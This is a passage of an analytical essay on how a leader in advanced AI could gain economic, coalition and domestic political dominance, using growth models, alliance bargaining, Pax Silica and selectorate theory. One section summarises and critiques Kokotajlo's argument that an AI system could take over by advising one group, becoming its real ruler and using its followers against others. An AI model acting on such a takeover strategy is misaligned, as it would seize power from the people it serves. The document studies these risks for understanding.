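Davidson's essay gives reasons why a lead might grow or shrink, but doesn't specify how strong each would have to be. Sytsma (2026) tries to find that threshold in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND. In Sytsma's account, a decisive economic advantage begins when an early lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time.

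His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, the hardware available to run it, and their other capital. These gaps determine the gap in income. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal.

When hardware is plentiful, and after any initial head start has faded, two equations determine whether the lead grows:

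yearly change in quality gap = λ*x* × (quality gap) + β × (use gap)

yearly change in use gap = ρ × (quality gap) + λ*z* × (use gap)

The number λ*x* is normally negative, because copying closes the quality gap, and λ*z* is negative because the leader runs out of new uses for AI while the follower catches up. The other two numbers work in the leader's favour. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If both λs are negative, the lead shrinks when

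λ*x* × λ*z* > β × ρ

and widens when the right-hand side is larger.

Suppose both λs are −0.2 and the leader is slightly ahead in both quality and use, which gives it 22% more income than the follower. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap closes at 10% a year, and after 20 years the leader's income is only 3% higher. If copying is equally fast but β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap widens at 10% a year, and after 20 years the leader has 4.4 times the follower's income.

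If λ*x* is positive, the lead always widens. Sytsma uses this case to represent an intelligence explosion, in which better AI makes it easier to develop still better AI.

A shortage of hardware might seem to help the follower, since it stops the leader from using its AI as widely as it would like. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. Let μ measure how strongly extra income turns into hardware, and let λ*h* be the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. With λ*x* negative, the lead widens if

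β × μ > λ*x* × (λ*h* + μ).

With β at 0.3 and both λs at −0.2, the lead shrinks if μ is 0.05 and widens if μ is 0.1. Sytsma treats a μ of 0.1 as roughly equivalent to spending an extra 10% of national output on AI infrastructure every year, which he compares to wartime mobilisation.

He ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The table shows the simulated results over 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

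| Head start | Investment responds | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, but to less than 100-fold | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start has little effect on whether the lead widens, but it makes an extreme lead more likely. In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, so a lead that is "decisive" in the model can look unremarkable for decades.

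These percentages reflect the parameter ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He drew λ*x* evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so in about five eighths of the simulations AI progress reinforced itself and the lead was certain to widen. He drew β and ρ between 0 and 1, which makes their product 0.25 on average, while the product of the two negative λs could not exceed 0.11. These ranges ensured that most of the simulations would diverge. Sytsma says the results aren't forecasts.

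In the model, the leader can reach 100 times the follower's income without an intelligence explosion, but this is rare. Of the 2,024 simulations with a lead this large, 96% involved self-reinforcing AI progress. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the others, and the loop between using AI and improving it accounted for two.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. A package of measures to restrict the leader's computing power and slow its expansion prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of simulations without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6% of those with it. The 68% figure comes from only about 80 simulations. It also isn't clear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such measures, unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

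### Foreign factories, embargoes and taxes

Other countries control things that the leader would need. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and Davidson expects American AI companies to make the most money by combining their AI with these. For example, an American AI system might direct workers in a German factory as they build the first advanced robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more.

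A country doesn't necessarily own the industry within its borders, though. European companies owned many of the mines and railways in colonial Africa, and these did little for the people who lived beside them. Davidson suggests that a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, whereas several competing companies might have to leave most of them to the Germans.

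The same applies to suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML could reject a bad offer and wait if a second AI developer were six months behind the first, but waiting would be much less attractive if the leader could keep its monopoly for years. Raw materials are probably a weaker constraint in the long run. Binder argues that their scarcity isn't a hard barrier to growth, but a country can still lack access to minerals that are plentiful elsewhere.

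Suppliers could also refuse all trade with the leader. Davidson considers a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, and if output doubled every year, it would regain its old level in about 19 months. But if the leader's output fell to a fifth and everyone else's to a third, its share would drop to 47%, and the others could outgrow it by trading among themselves. An embargo is therefore most likely to work before the leader can replace what its suppliers provide, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see and each supplier has the most to gain from selling.

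Host countries could instead let the leader's companies in and tax them. Suppose these companies earn 80% of the world's income, 30 points from production at home and 50 from production abroad. If other governments tax the foreign income at 40%, the leader's side keeps 60% of world income. If they confiscate all the foreign income, it keeps 30%. Taxation could thus prevent the leader from outgrowing the rest of the world, if the hosts were strong enough to collect the taxes and could spend the money on something useful. The money would be less useful if the leader refused to sell them its best AI and robots.

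### When fast growth ends

Suppose that in the growth example, neither the leader nor everyone else combined can produce more than 50 units. With *k* at 0.015, the leader reaches this limit after 32 years, when the others produce 1.9 units and the leader's share is 96%. The leader's output then stays at 50 units while the others catch up, which takes about 33 more years and reduces the leader's share to half. If the limit were 10 units, the leader's share would never rise above 86%.

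Davidson's second argument is that a leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output when space industry became practical, and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, would keep its share even after everyone else had caught up technologically.

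It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. If each country claimed resources in space in proportion to its economic output, one with 60% of the world economy would get 60% of the solar system's resources. It would get more only if the first to arrive could keep the others out, which Davidson considers plausible but doesn't try to settle. Other countries might also anticipate this and try to stop it, for the same reasons that make preventive war tempting.

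Having only a limited period of fast growth is an even bigger problem for a single company. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later found it more plausible because the nine months might begin after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software.

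### From output to control

In the growth example, the others produce almost twice as much at the end as they did at the start. If the leader then stops trading with them, they still have that output, so the leader needs something they fear or can't do without to get its way.

Other countries' dependence on the leader's goods would be one source of power over them, as Belmora found when it scrapped its old software. A leader that outgrew the world by keeping its technology at home would create less of this dependence than one that sold to everybody, but selling widely would help other countries catch up. The leader would therefore have to compromise, perhaps by renting out AI services that it could switch off while keeping the designs secret.

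Greater output can also pay for more military power, the other obvious source of dominance. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output has recently taken about 30 years to double. But the comparison works only if the extra output comes from better technology. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings and would imply a 90-year lead, yet American weapons are not 90 years ahead of British ones.

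Even a very large economic lead may not be enough to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either country on matters it considers vital. A leader would have to neutralise such weapons, and would need time to turn factories and discoveries into working defences. Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would lead to political or military dominance, because that also depends on deterrence, institutions and what the leader chooses to do.

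Somebody must also be able to direct the output. If thousands of competing firms produced 98% of the world's goods inside one country, its government would control only what it could tax or command, and its voters might prefer to spend that on themselves. A small group or an AI system that owned the factories outright would not have this problem. A government that controlled a large part of the output could use it to offer other countries terms that no rival could match.

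## Gaining dominance through voluntary alliances

Even a controller with by far the best AI would at first lack some of what it needs to dominate everyone else. It could offer other countries good terms to supply what it lacks. In this section, the controller is usually a state with leading AI companies, such as the United States.

### What each side brings

No country makes everything that advanced AI requires. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, the writer Sebastian Mallaby pointed out that even the United States relies on lithography machines from the Netherlands and chip factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. Partners can also supply money, minerals, land and electricity for data centres, or soldiers and bases in a war. Some can offer little except legitimacy, which helps because a rule that thirty governments have signed is harder to dismiss as one country's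 attempt to run the world.

In return, the controller can offer access to its AI, protection from other countries' weapons, and a share of its economic growth. Most of the growth would come later, so its value to a partner depends on whether the controller will keep its word. A partner gains by joining if

income as a member + *q* × promised future gains > outside option,

where *q* is the chance that the controller keeps its promise.

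Suppose a country earns 10 units on its own. If it joined the controller's alliance, it would give up some land and electricity, receive AI services, and end up with 9. The controller also promises it another 4 from future growth. The country should join if it thinks the controller is more than 25% likely to keep the promise. It may well doubt that, since the controller will be stronger by the time it has to keep the promise. But if the country could earn only 7 on its own, it should join even if it were certain the controller would break the promise.

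### Recruiting countries one at a time

A controller can lower what a country earns by staying out of its bloc just by recruiting the country's neighbours. Suppose the controller recruits countries A, B and C in turn, and each earns 10 when there is no bloc. An outsider earns 7 once one other country has joined and 4 once two have, because members buy from each other and get the best AI first.

| Country | Others already in the bloc | Outside option | What the controller must offer |
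|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10 | Just over 10 |
| B | A | 7 | Just over 7 |
| C | A and B | 4 | Just over 4 |
| Total | | | Just over 21 |

Every country does better by accepting than by refusing, yet the three now have about 21 units between them instead of 30. The controller can gain even if the bloc reduces total output. If the bloc produced 25 units in all, the controller would keep almost 4 after paying its members, although the world would be 5 units poorer.

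The three countries do worse if they think ahead. Suppose a refusal is final and the controller would pay 10 for a single member if it had to. A can work out that if it refuses, B and C will join anyway and leave it with 4. So A should accept anything above 4, and the same goes for B and C. The controller needs to pay only a little over 12 in total.

The countries could protect themselves by agreeing to join together or not at all. The controller would then have to offer them more than 30 units in total, which it would do only if the bloc produced more than that. But it could try to break the agreement by offering A 11 units to sign alone. If A accepted, the controller would again need to offer B and C only 7 and 4, for a total of about 22.

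This depends on the bloc harming outsiders, but some alliances help them. If members used their AI to discover medicines that became cheap everywhere, outsiders would earn more as the bloc grew, and latecomers could demand better terms than A got.

### Gruber and the test of consent

Lloyd Gruber's *Power politics and the free trade bandwagon* (2001) studied a similar situation in trade. Many developing countries had recently become enthusiastic about free trade agreements. Gruber argued that many governments joined defensively, because they didn't want to be left behind while their neighbours went ahead, whereas theorists of international cooperation usually assumed that countries joined because everyone gained. He calls the neighbours' ability to remove the status quo without a country's consent "go-it-alone power".

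One of his cases is NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States and Canada already had their own free trade agreement when Mexico began negotiating. Mexico could therefore no longer choose a North America in which neither neighbour had an advantage over it in the other's market. Its choice was between joining and staying outside. (Mexico's leaders also wanted a treaty that would make their market reforms hard to reverse, so fear of exclusion needn't have been the whole reason.)

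Whether an alliance like this is still voluntary depends on why C's outside option fell from 10 to 4, because this report's definition requires that the controller does not make refusal worse for C. If A and B found each other better trading partners, C lost those 6 units to competition and would have lost them even if the controller had never approached it. C would prefer a world without the bloc, but nobody has punished it for refusing.

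Now suppose that C lost only 2 of the 6 units to competition. It lost the other 4 because the controller, to make non-members join, barred them from buying chips. Without that rule, C's outside option would be 8. If C now joins for 5 units, the controller has coerced it, even though C signed the same document as A.

A harder case is a controller that overpays A, which it doesn't much need, because A's membership will let it recruit B and C for less. It hasn't threatened anyone, but it has deliberately made refusal worse for B and C. The company that priced its services below cost so that Belmora would scrap its old systems raised the same difficulty. One practical test is whether a country that stays out can still buy what it needs on ordinary terms.

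### From the entente to Pax Silica

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an alliance, which he called an "entente", to win the AI race. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes it as an informal coalition of democracies that would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear lead. The coalition would control the supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It would also offer autocracies a share of AI's benefits to persuade them to stop competing.

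The plan thus combines two routes. Democracies would join because they would benefit from membership, while their adversaries would eventually accept a deal partly because the coalition had made refusing worse for them.

The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* that adversaries would respond by racing. If the West pursued an entente, he argued, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety. Both sides would then lose massively if either finished first, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. This argument is much weaker if the leader can control what it builds. Even then, a rival might prefer racing or fighting to accepting terms from a coalition that could soon rewrite them.

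Amodei developed the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which compares a country facing another with a three-year lead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend each other, coordinate their safety rules, and spread AI's economic benefits among themselves. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression but would otherwise keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined.

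The coalition would grow by making it "less and less attractive to be outside". Whether that would be coercive depends on whom it would cut off, which Amodei leaves unclear. He proposes denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition in one place and denying chips to "adversaries" in another. If only adversaries lost access, a neutral country could stay out and keep buying chips, but if every outsider did, it would be punished for refusing to join, much as C was. Barring a country because it would build weapons to attack the members is easier to defend than barring it because it hasn't joined.

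Current Affairs also criticized him for dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, at a time when the American president had just invaded another country. Even a partner that trusted that president could not be sure of the next one. Anthropic has been open about wanting the United States and its allies to have a long lead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argued that they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on the answers of American models.

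The US government has meanwhile assembled a looser coalition that is less selective about its members. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), officials from the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed a declaration on 12 December 2025 launching Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined soon afterwards. The European Union at first stayed out, as did the Netherlands, which *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called a crucial player in semiconductors.

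Pax Silica had 24 members by late June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The timing fits Gruber's account, but it doesn't show that Europe joined out of fear. In the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), officials cited more secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business as reasons for joining. Fear and these expected benefits could both have played a part.

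The projects that came with membership show what the United States and its partners are trading. The United States promised $50 million for PaxPass, a platform meant to speed up shipments of goods for AI, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). It also planned a zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. The Philippines plans to host an industrial hub. Partners have also supplied legitimacy. In June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration that, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it, committed them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Amodei wants his coalition to do nearly the opposite and adopt coordinated regulation.

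None of this amounts to a binding alliance. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* says the founding declaration doesn't appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, and that Taiwan, which dominates chip manufacturing, takes part without having signed it.

On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants, none of them an EU country, signed a further declaration in San Francisco (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect and resolved to set up working groups, including one on supply chains and another on security. They recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the United States did not promise to supply its best AI to anyone.

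Many partners care most about access to the best AI, and that access has proved unreliable. In the same month that Pax Silica expanded, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National reports that officials feared the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. A State Department representative said that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. According to AI Directory, French President Emmanuel Macron took the dispute as a sign of what could happen if the United States can "turn off the switch" for its allies.

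The cut-off may have been a sensible response to a security problem. It still lowered *q* for every partner, because a promise of access is worth less if the controller can withdraw it within days for reasons unrelated to the partner's conduct.

So far, joining Pax Silica looks voluntary for most members. The coalition's declarations set no penalty for staying out, and a country that left would still have its factories and mines. With the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and India taking part, its members produce more than half of world output, the share a bloc would need before it could gain economic dominance by outgrowing the rest of the world. But Pax Silica doesn't direct that output, and several members trade heavily with China.

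### Countries without frontier AI

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that the greatest losers from AI could be entire countries. By his count, 193 countries have no company that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems available. If AI puts Americans out of work, their government can at least tax American AI companies and share the proceeds, but the German and Brazilian governments have no such companies to tax. Exporters in those countries would still have to compete with foreign firms that used better AI, and hospitals and banks there would still face criminals who used it.

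He argues that American companies and officials might restrict access because foreign developers can copy a model, criminals and hostile states can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model to a small group that at first included no foreign firms or governments. When Anthropic wanted to admit more users, the US government intervened. By late May, a handful of American firms had been using the most capable model for two months.

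A two-month gap probably matters little for much of the economy. A company that takes two years to build a factory won't gain much from learning in March what its competitors learn in May. But the gap can matter more in fields where how good you need to be depends on what your opponent has. A bank's defences might be excellent by last year's standards and still fail against an attacker with this year's model. Leicht mentions financial trading as another example. He also expects the gap to become harder to close as training costs rise and companies use their own models to build better ones.

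Leicht thinks the obvious response, for a country to build its own AI and protect it from American competition, would usually fail. If a government forced its firms to use second-rate AI, their products would become more expensive or worse, so those firms would need protection too, and protection would spread from one industry to the next. South Korea and Taiwan did successfully shelter young industries before exposing them to world markets, but they were catching up and growing faster than the countries they would compete with. An ageing European country that sheltered itself from a fast-growing American economy would be further behind when the protection ended.

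He recommends moving closer to the United States instead. American developers need sites, electricity and funding for data centres, and many Americans oppose having data centres nearby. Another country could host them in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. If the United States later cut off that access, it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for. Countries with military bases or essential exports might get similar terms without building anything.

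As with the deposits of chips that Patell and Guest discuss, breaking the promise would bring an immediate loss. But the protection is only as large as that loss. If a host supplied 20% of an AI company's computing power, cutting off that supply would hurt the company a great deal. If the company then tripled its capacity at home, the host's share would fall to about 8%, and the same threat would be a much weaker deterrent.

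Countries can also specialise in things that AI makes more valuable. The Netherlands already makes lithography machines, and South Korea makes memory chips. Germany, Italy and Japan could manufacture the robots that AI designs, and India could produce the medicines it designs. Leicht thinks these positions would give countries the money and time to find new ones, though he doesn't claim that any of them would last forever. He admits that his strategy requires partners to accept deep dependence and a degree of "geopolitical submission".

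His advice may be right for each country and still weaken them as a group. Every government that offers electricity in exchange for access enlarges the American lead, which makes the next government more desperate for a deal. Countries that negotiated together could ask for more, as A, B and C could. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly argues that Europe has a near-monopoly on the most advanced lithography but loses bargaining power because it has no cohesive chip policy.

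### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Countries that support a newcomer can later lose control of it. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small forces that conquered much larger opponents with local help.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and many of its subjects and neighbours resented it. In 1520 an uprising drove him out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, and he took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering rebellion. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed his weakened force, but they joined him instead. So did other cities, though some stayed neutral or later changed sides. When he attacked the capital again in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up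 roughly 1% of the army or less. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the region.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a peaceful meeting, ambushed him, and gave orders through him before having him killed. Pizarro then allied with some of the Inca generals to take Cuzco, the capital, and ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but by then it was too late to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards completed their conquest in 1572.

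Afonso de Albuquerque had the more limited aim of capturing ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control trade there. He usually had about a thousand Europeans and, like the others, depended on local allies. By 1513 he had taken most of the ports he wanted.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology than the people they met and more experience of this kind of conquest. They knew which promises they could break and how much their allies would tolerate, while their opponents often misjudged them. He concludes that an AI system acting for itself might not need miraculous weapons to take over. It could advise one group in a conflict with another, become that group's real ruler, and use the people who obeyed it against those who didn't.

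Kokotajlo is not a historian, and his readers raised serious objections. The most common was that disease was a major cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived when the Incas were suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The historian Matthew Restall gives disease more weight. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he explains the outcome mostly by disease, disunity among native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

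Kokotajlo's best answer is Afonso, who won without the help of plague or civil war, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than him. But Afonso was the only one of the three who didn't try to conquer whole empires. The cases therefore suggest that a small force can seize important positions in a stable region if it finds allies. They give much weaker evidence that it could take over a large, healthy and united state.

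Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose three spectacular successes and ignored the failures. He replies that three conquerors from one small part of Europe in one generation can't be a coincidence, and that the Aztecs and Incas had the two biggest empires in the Americas, so there were no comparable failures to leave out. He adds that he predicted a third case would exist and then found Afonso. Finding a third success still doesn't show how often such expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, a Spanish commander whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513.

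These failures matter a lot for estimating how likely a small force is to win, but less for predicting what happens to its allies if it does. Evidence about the allies' fate is limited. Kokotajlo doesn't say what became of Afonso's allies. The Tlaxcalans lost their independence but kept their own council and some privileges under the Spanish crown for generations. The Spaniards had a reason to leave their former allies something because they still needed local people to farm, mine and pay tribute, but a controller with enough robots would not have that reason.

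The allies had understandable reasons for joining Cortés. They already had a powerful enemy in the Aztecs and could not have known how many more Spaniards would come. Once some cities had joined him, staying loyal to the Aztecs also became more dangerous for the rest. If the allies made a mistake, it was accepting promises when they could have demanded something that Cortés couldn't take back.

### How allies become dispensable

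A controller values an ally for what it cannot yet do without that ally. Suppose the controller can use 100 units of factory output a year. In the first year it makes 40 units itself, and two allies can each supply 30. Its own output then doubles every year.

| Year | Controller's own output | Loss if one ally leaves | Loss if both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
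| 3 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

In the first year, the controller needs both allies and would pay them up to 60 units in total. In the second, it still needs 20 units, but either ally can supply them, so the allies can undercut each other until the price barely covers the supplier's costs. They therefore lose most of their bargaining power a year before the controller becomes self-sufficient. If they negotiated together, they could still get up to 20 units in the second year, but nothing in the third.

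If the controller had promised to pay the allies a total of 30 units a year, it would gain by keeping its promise in the first year but lose by keeping it in the other two. The allies should therefore ask for most of their payment at the start, in a form they can keep using, such as factories on their own soil or AI models they can run without the controller's permission. Either would be much better than a discount on next decade's AI services.

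The allies might also try to slow the controller's growth by withholding their contributions, but an ally that did this alone would lose its payment immediately and delay the controller's self-sufficiency only a little. Some contributions are harder to replace than others. AI could plausibly design a new lithography machine, and robots could take over the work in a factory, but neither could supply another government's signature or its consent to a military base. Allies that mainly supply legitimacy might therefore remain useful for longer, provided the controller still cares whether others regard its power as legitimate.

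## Winning over the people whose cooperation is needed

An allied government can promise a controller minerals and military bases, but people have to dig the minerals and guard the bases. Even a dictator needs soldiers to arrest crowds, officials to collect taxes and financiers to lend him money, and any of them might refuse. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik, 2012) quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead the soldiers who guarded him "like men, by their opinion".

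In this section the controller is usually a ruler or a small group inside one state. A company could buy officials in much the same way, as Belmora's supplier did, and so could an AI system with money to spend.

### Why supporters stay loyal

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It might be half of the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, officials and business owners in a dictatorship.

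The ruler keeps the coalition's support by providing private goods, such as cash, licences and well-paid jobs, which go only to its members, and public goods, such as clean water and a free press, which benefit everyone.

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) restates the model mathematically. A challenger tries to form a coalition of the same size as the ruler's, and it must include at least one of the ruler's supporters. If any supporter prefers the challenger's offer, the ruler falls. The challenger can pay generously at first, but he can't promise to keep a defector on, because once in power he chooses the people he likes, and they may not include the defector.

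Suppose that the ruler's revenue is 100 units a year, the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate has a million. For simplicity, suppose also that nothing is spent on public goods, and that supporters value every unit equally but care half as much about each year as about the year before. The challenger can offer each supporter at most 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 units in his first year. After that, a defector has a one in a thousand chance of a place in the coalition, which is worth almost nothing. A supporter who expects 0.05 units every year from the ruler values that at 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 and so on, which adds up to 0.1. The ruler can therefore keep everyone loyal for just over 0.05 units each, or about 50 units a year in total.

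More generally, if the ruler pays each supporter *z* a year,

value of staying = *z* ÷ (1 − δ)

value of defecting = *R* ÷ *W* + (*W* ÷ *S*) × δ × *z* ÷ (1 − δ),

where *R* is revenue, *W* is the size of the coalition, *S* is the size of the selectorate and δ is the weight that supporters give to the next year. The ruler pays the smallest *z* that makes staying at least as good as defecting. With δ at 0.5 and a coalition of 1,000, the price depends on how many other people could fill their places.

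| Size of selectorate | Defector's chance of a place later | Price of each supporter | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.067 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.10 | 0 |

Supporters who are easy to replace need little reward to stay loyal, because they have so much to lose from a change of ruler. The tsars drew their senior officials from the nobility, whereas Stalin could promote almost anyone, so his subordinates knew he could easily replace them.

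The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of small coalitions often have power of their own, through seniority or competence, and would keep it under a new ruler. Winning them over would therefore take more than the model predicts.

### Automating nine posts in ten

Now suppose that AI systems can do the work of 900 of the 1,000 supporters. If the other 100 still cost 0.05 units each, the ruler pays his supporters 5 units a year instead of 50. Before paying for the AI systems, he keeps 95 units instead of 50, so he would gain from automating as long as the systems cost less than 45 units a year.

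Everyone else could lose too. Suppose that supplying the whole country with clean water costs 20 units a year and is worth 0.03 units to each supporter. Giving 1,000 supporters the same benefit in cash would cost 30 units, so the ruler provides the water and pays each of them only 0.02 units on top. This lowers his bill from 50 units to 40. Once automation reduces the number of supporters he needs to 100, he can replace the water's value to them with 3 units in cash. He then saves money by shutting off the water, and millions of people who never had any influence over him lose it.

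But the remaining supporters may become more expensive to keep. A challenger would now also need only 100 people, and could offer each of them up to 1 unit in his first year instead of 0.1. In the model, the amount the ruler must pay each supporter to stay loyal rises tenfold to 0.5 units, so he again pays 50 in total, and the money he spent on the machines has saved him nothing.

The amount the ruler must pay supporters depends heavily on whether the machines would work for a challenger. The calculation above assumes that they would serve whoever took office. Suppose instead that they obeyed only the present ruler, and that a challenger could raise just 10 units without them. The challenger could then offer each of the 100 supporters only 0.1 units, and the ruler could again keep them for about 0.05 each. The total bill of 5 units is realistic only if the machines obey the ruler alone, or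 if something else prevents a challenger from using them.

Insecurity can also lead supporters to demand more money. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that the ruler's supporters keep their places for good. Zeilberger considers the opposite extreme, in which they are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger. They then have no reason to prefer the ruler, who must match the challenger's best offer and has nothing left for himself. A hundred people who have just watched machines replace 900 of their colleagues could easily feel that insecure. They would want more money while the ruler still needed them, but they would have no leverage if he could replace them immediately.

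Zeilberger infers that supporters who survive a purge may end up better off, which could explain why they sometimes allow purges. But her model also predicts that insecurity leads rulers to spend more on public goods, and she admits that Stalin and Uganda's Idi Amin appear to contradict this. She suggests that the two rulers' potential challengers may have been too weak to bid against them.

Moving to the smaller coalition is dangerous for the ruler because the 900 would together lose 45 units a year, and they can still bring him down until the machines work. He would do best to keep paying them until the last machine was running, so steady wages are not a sign that the jobs of people in their position are safe.

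### The danger of arming one's own enforcers

Soldiers are the most dangerous supporters to depend on. Most dictators leave everyday repression to the police and security agencies, but only the army can stop tens of thousands of protesters. Svolik points out that the resources that let soldiers crush the ruler's opponents also let them turn on the ruler. He calls this a moral hazard. A dictator can reduce the risk by keeping the army weak, but that leaves the regime exposed to mass protest.

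Tunisia's rulers kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics, and even banned soldiers from joining the ruling party. When protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, President Ben Ali ordered the army to help. The army had few privileges to protect. Its chief of staff ignored the order, and Ben Ali fled the country.

The opposite danger arose in Cuba, where governments in the 1930s relied on the army to keep order. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill giving the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it complied.

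*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) finds that armies intervene in politics most often when the ruler faces a moderate threat from the public. A ruler who faces little threat doesn't need to give soldiers much power, and one who faces an overwhelming threat gives them whatever they ask for. When the threat is moderate, each side tests how far the other will go, and sometimes one misjudges. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif was popular when he forced out one army chief in 1998. His popularity had faded by the time he tried to dismiss the next one a year later, and the army deposed him.

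Rulers can make soldiers more loyal by tying the soldiers' fate to their own. In Syria, the Assad family favoured officers from its own Alawi minority, who feared they would fall with the regime. The army fought for the regime for more than a decade, but collapsed within two weeks when rebels attacked in late 2024.

Secret police create a similar problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models how security agents can use their political influence to take part of what the ruler gains from holding power. A ruler who replaced all these people with AI systems would still depend on the engineers who maintained the systems, and might have to pay them as a sultan paid his guards.

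### Which methods keep rulers in power

Gerschewski (2023) argues in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* that autocracies need to co-opt members of the elite, repress dissent and convince ordinary people that the regime deserves to rule. Political scientists call this last task legitimation. Some autocracies pursue it by stirring people up against an enemy, and others by keeping them passive and delivering results such as economic growth. Gerschewski bases the theory on 45 periods of autocratic rule in East Asia, and says that most autocracies lack the resources to do everything at once. Fast growth and cheap surveillance could make that easier for a controller of advanced AI.

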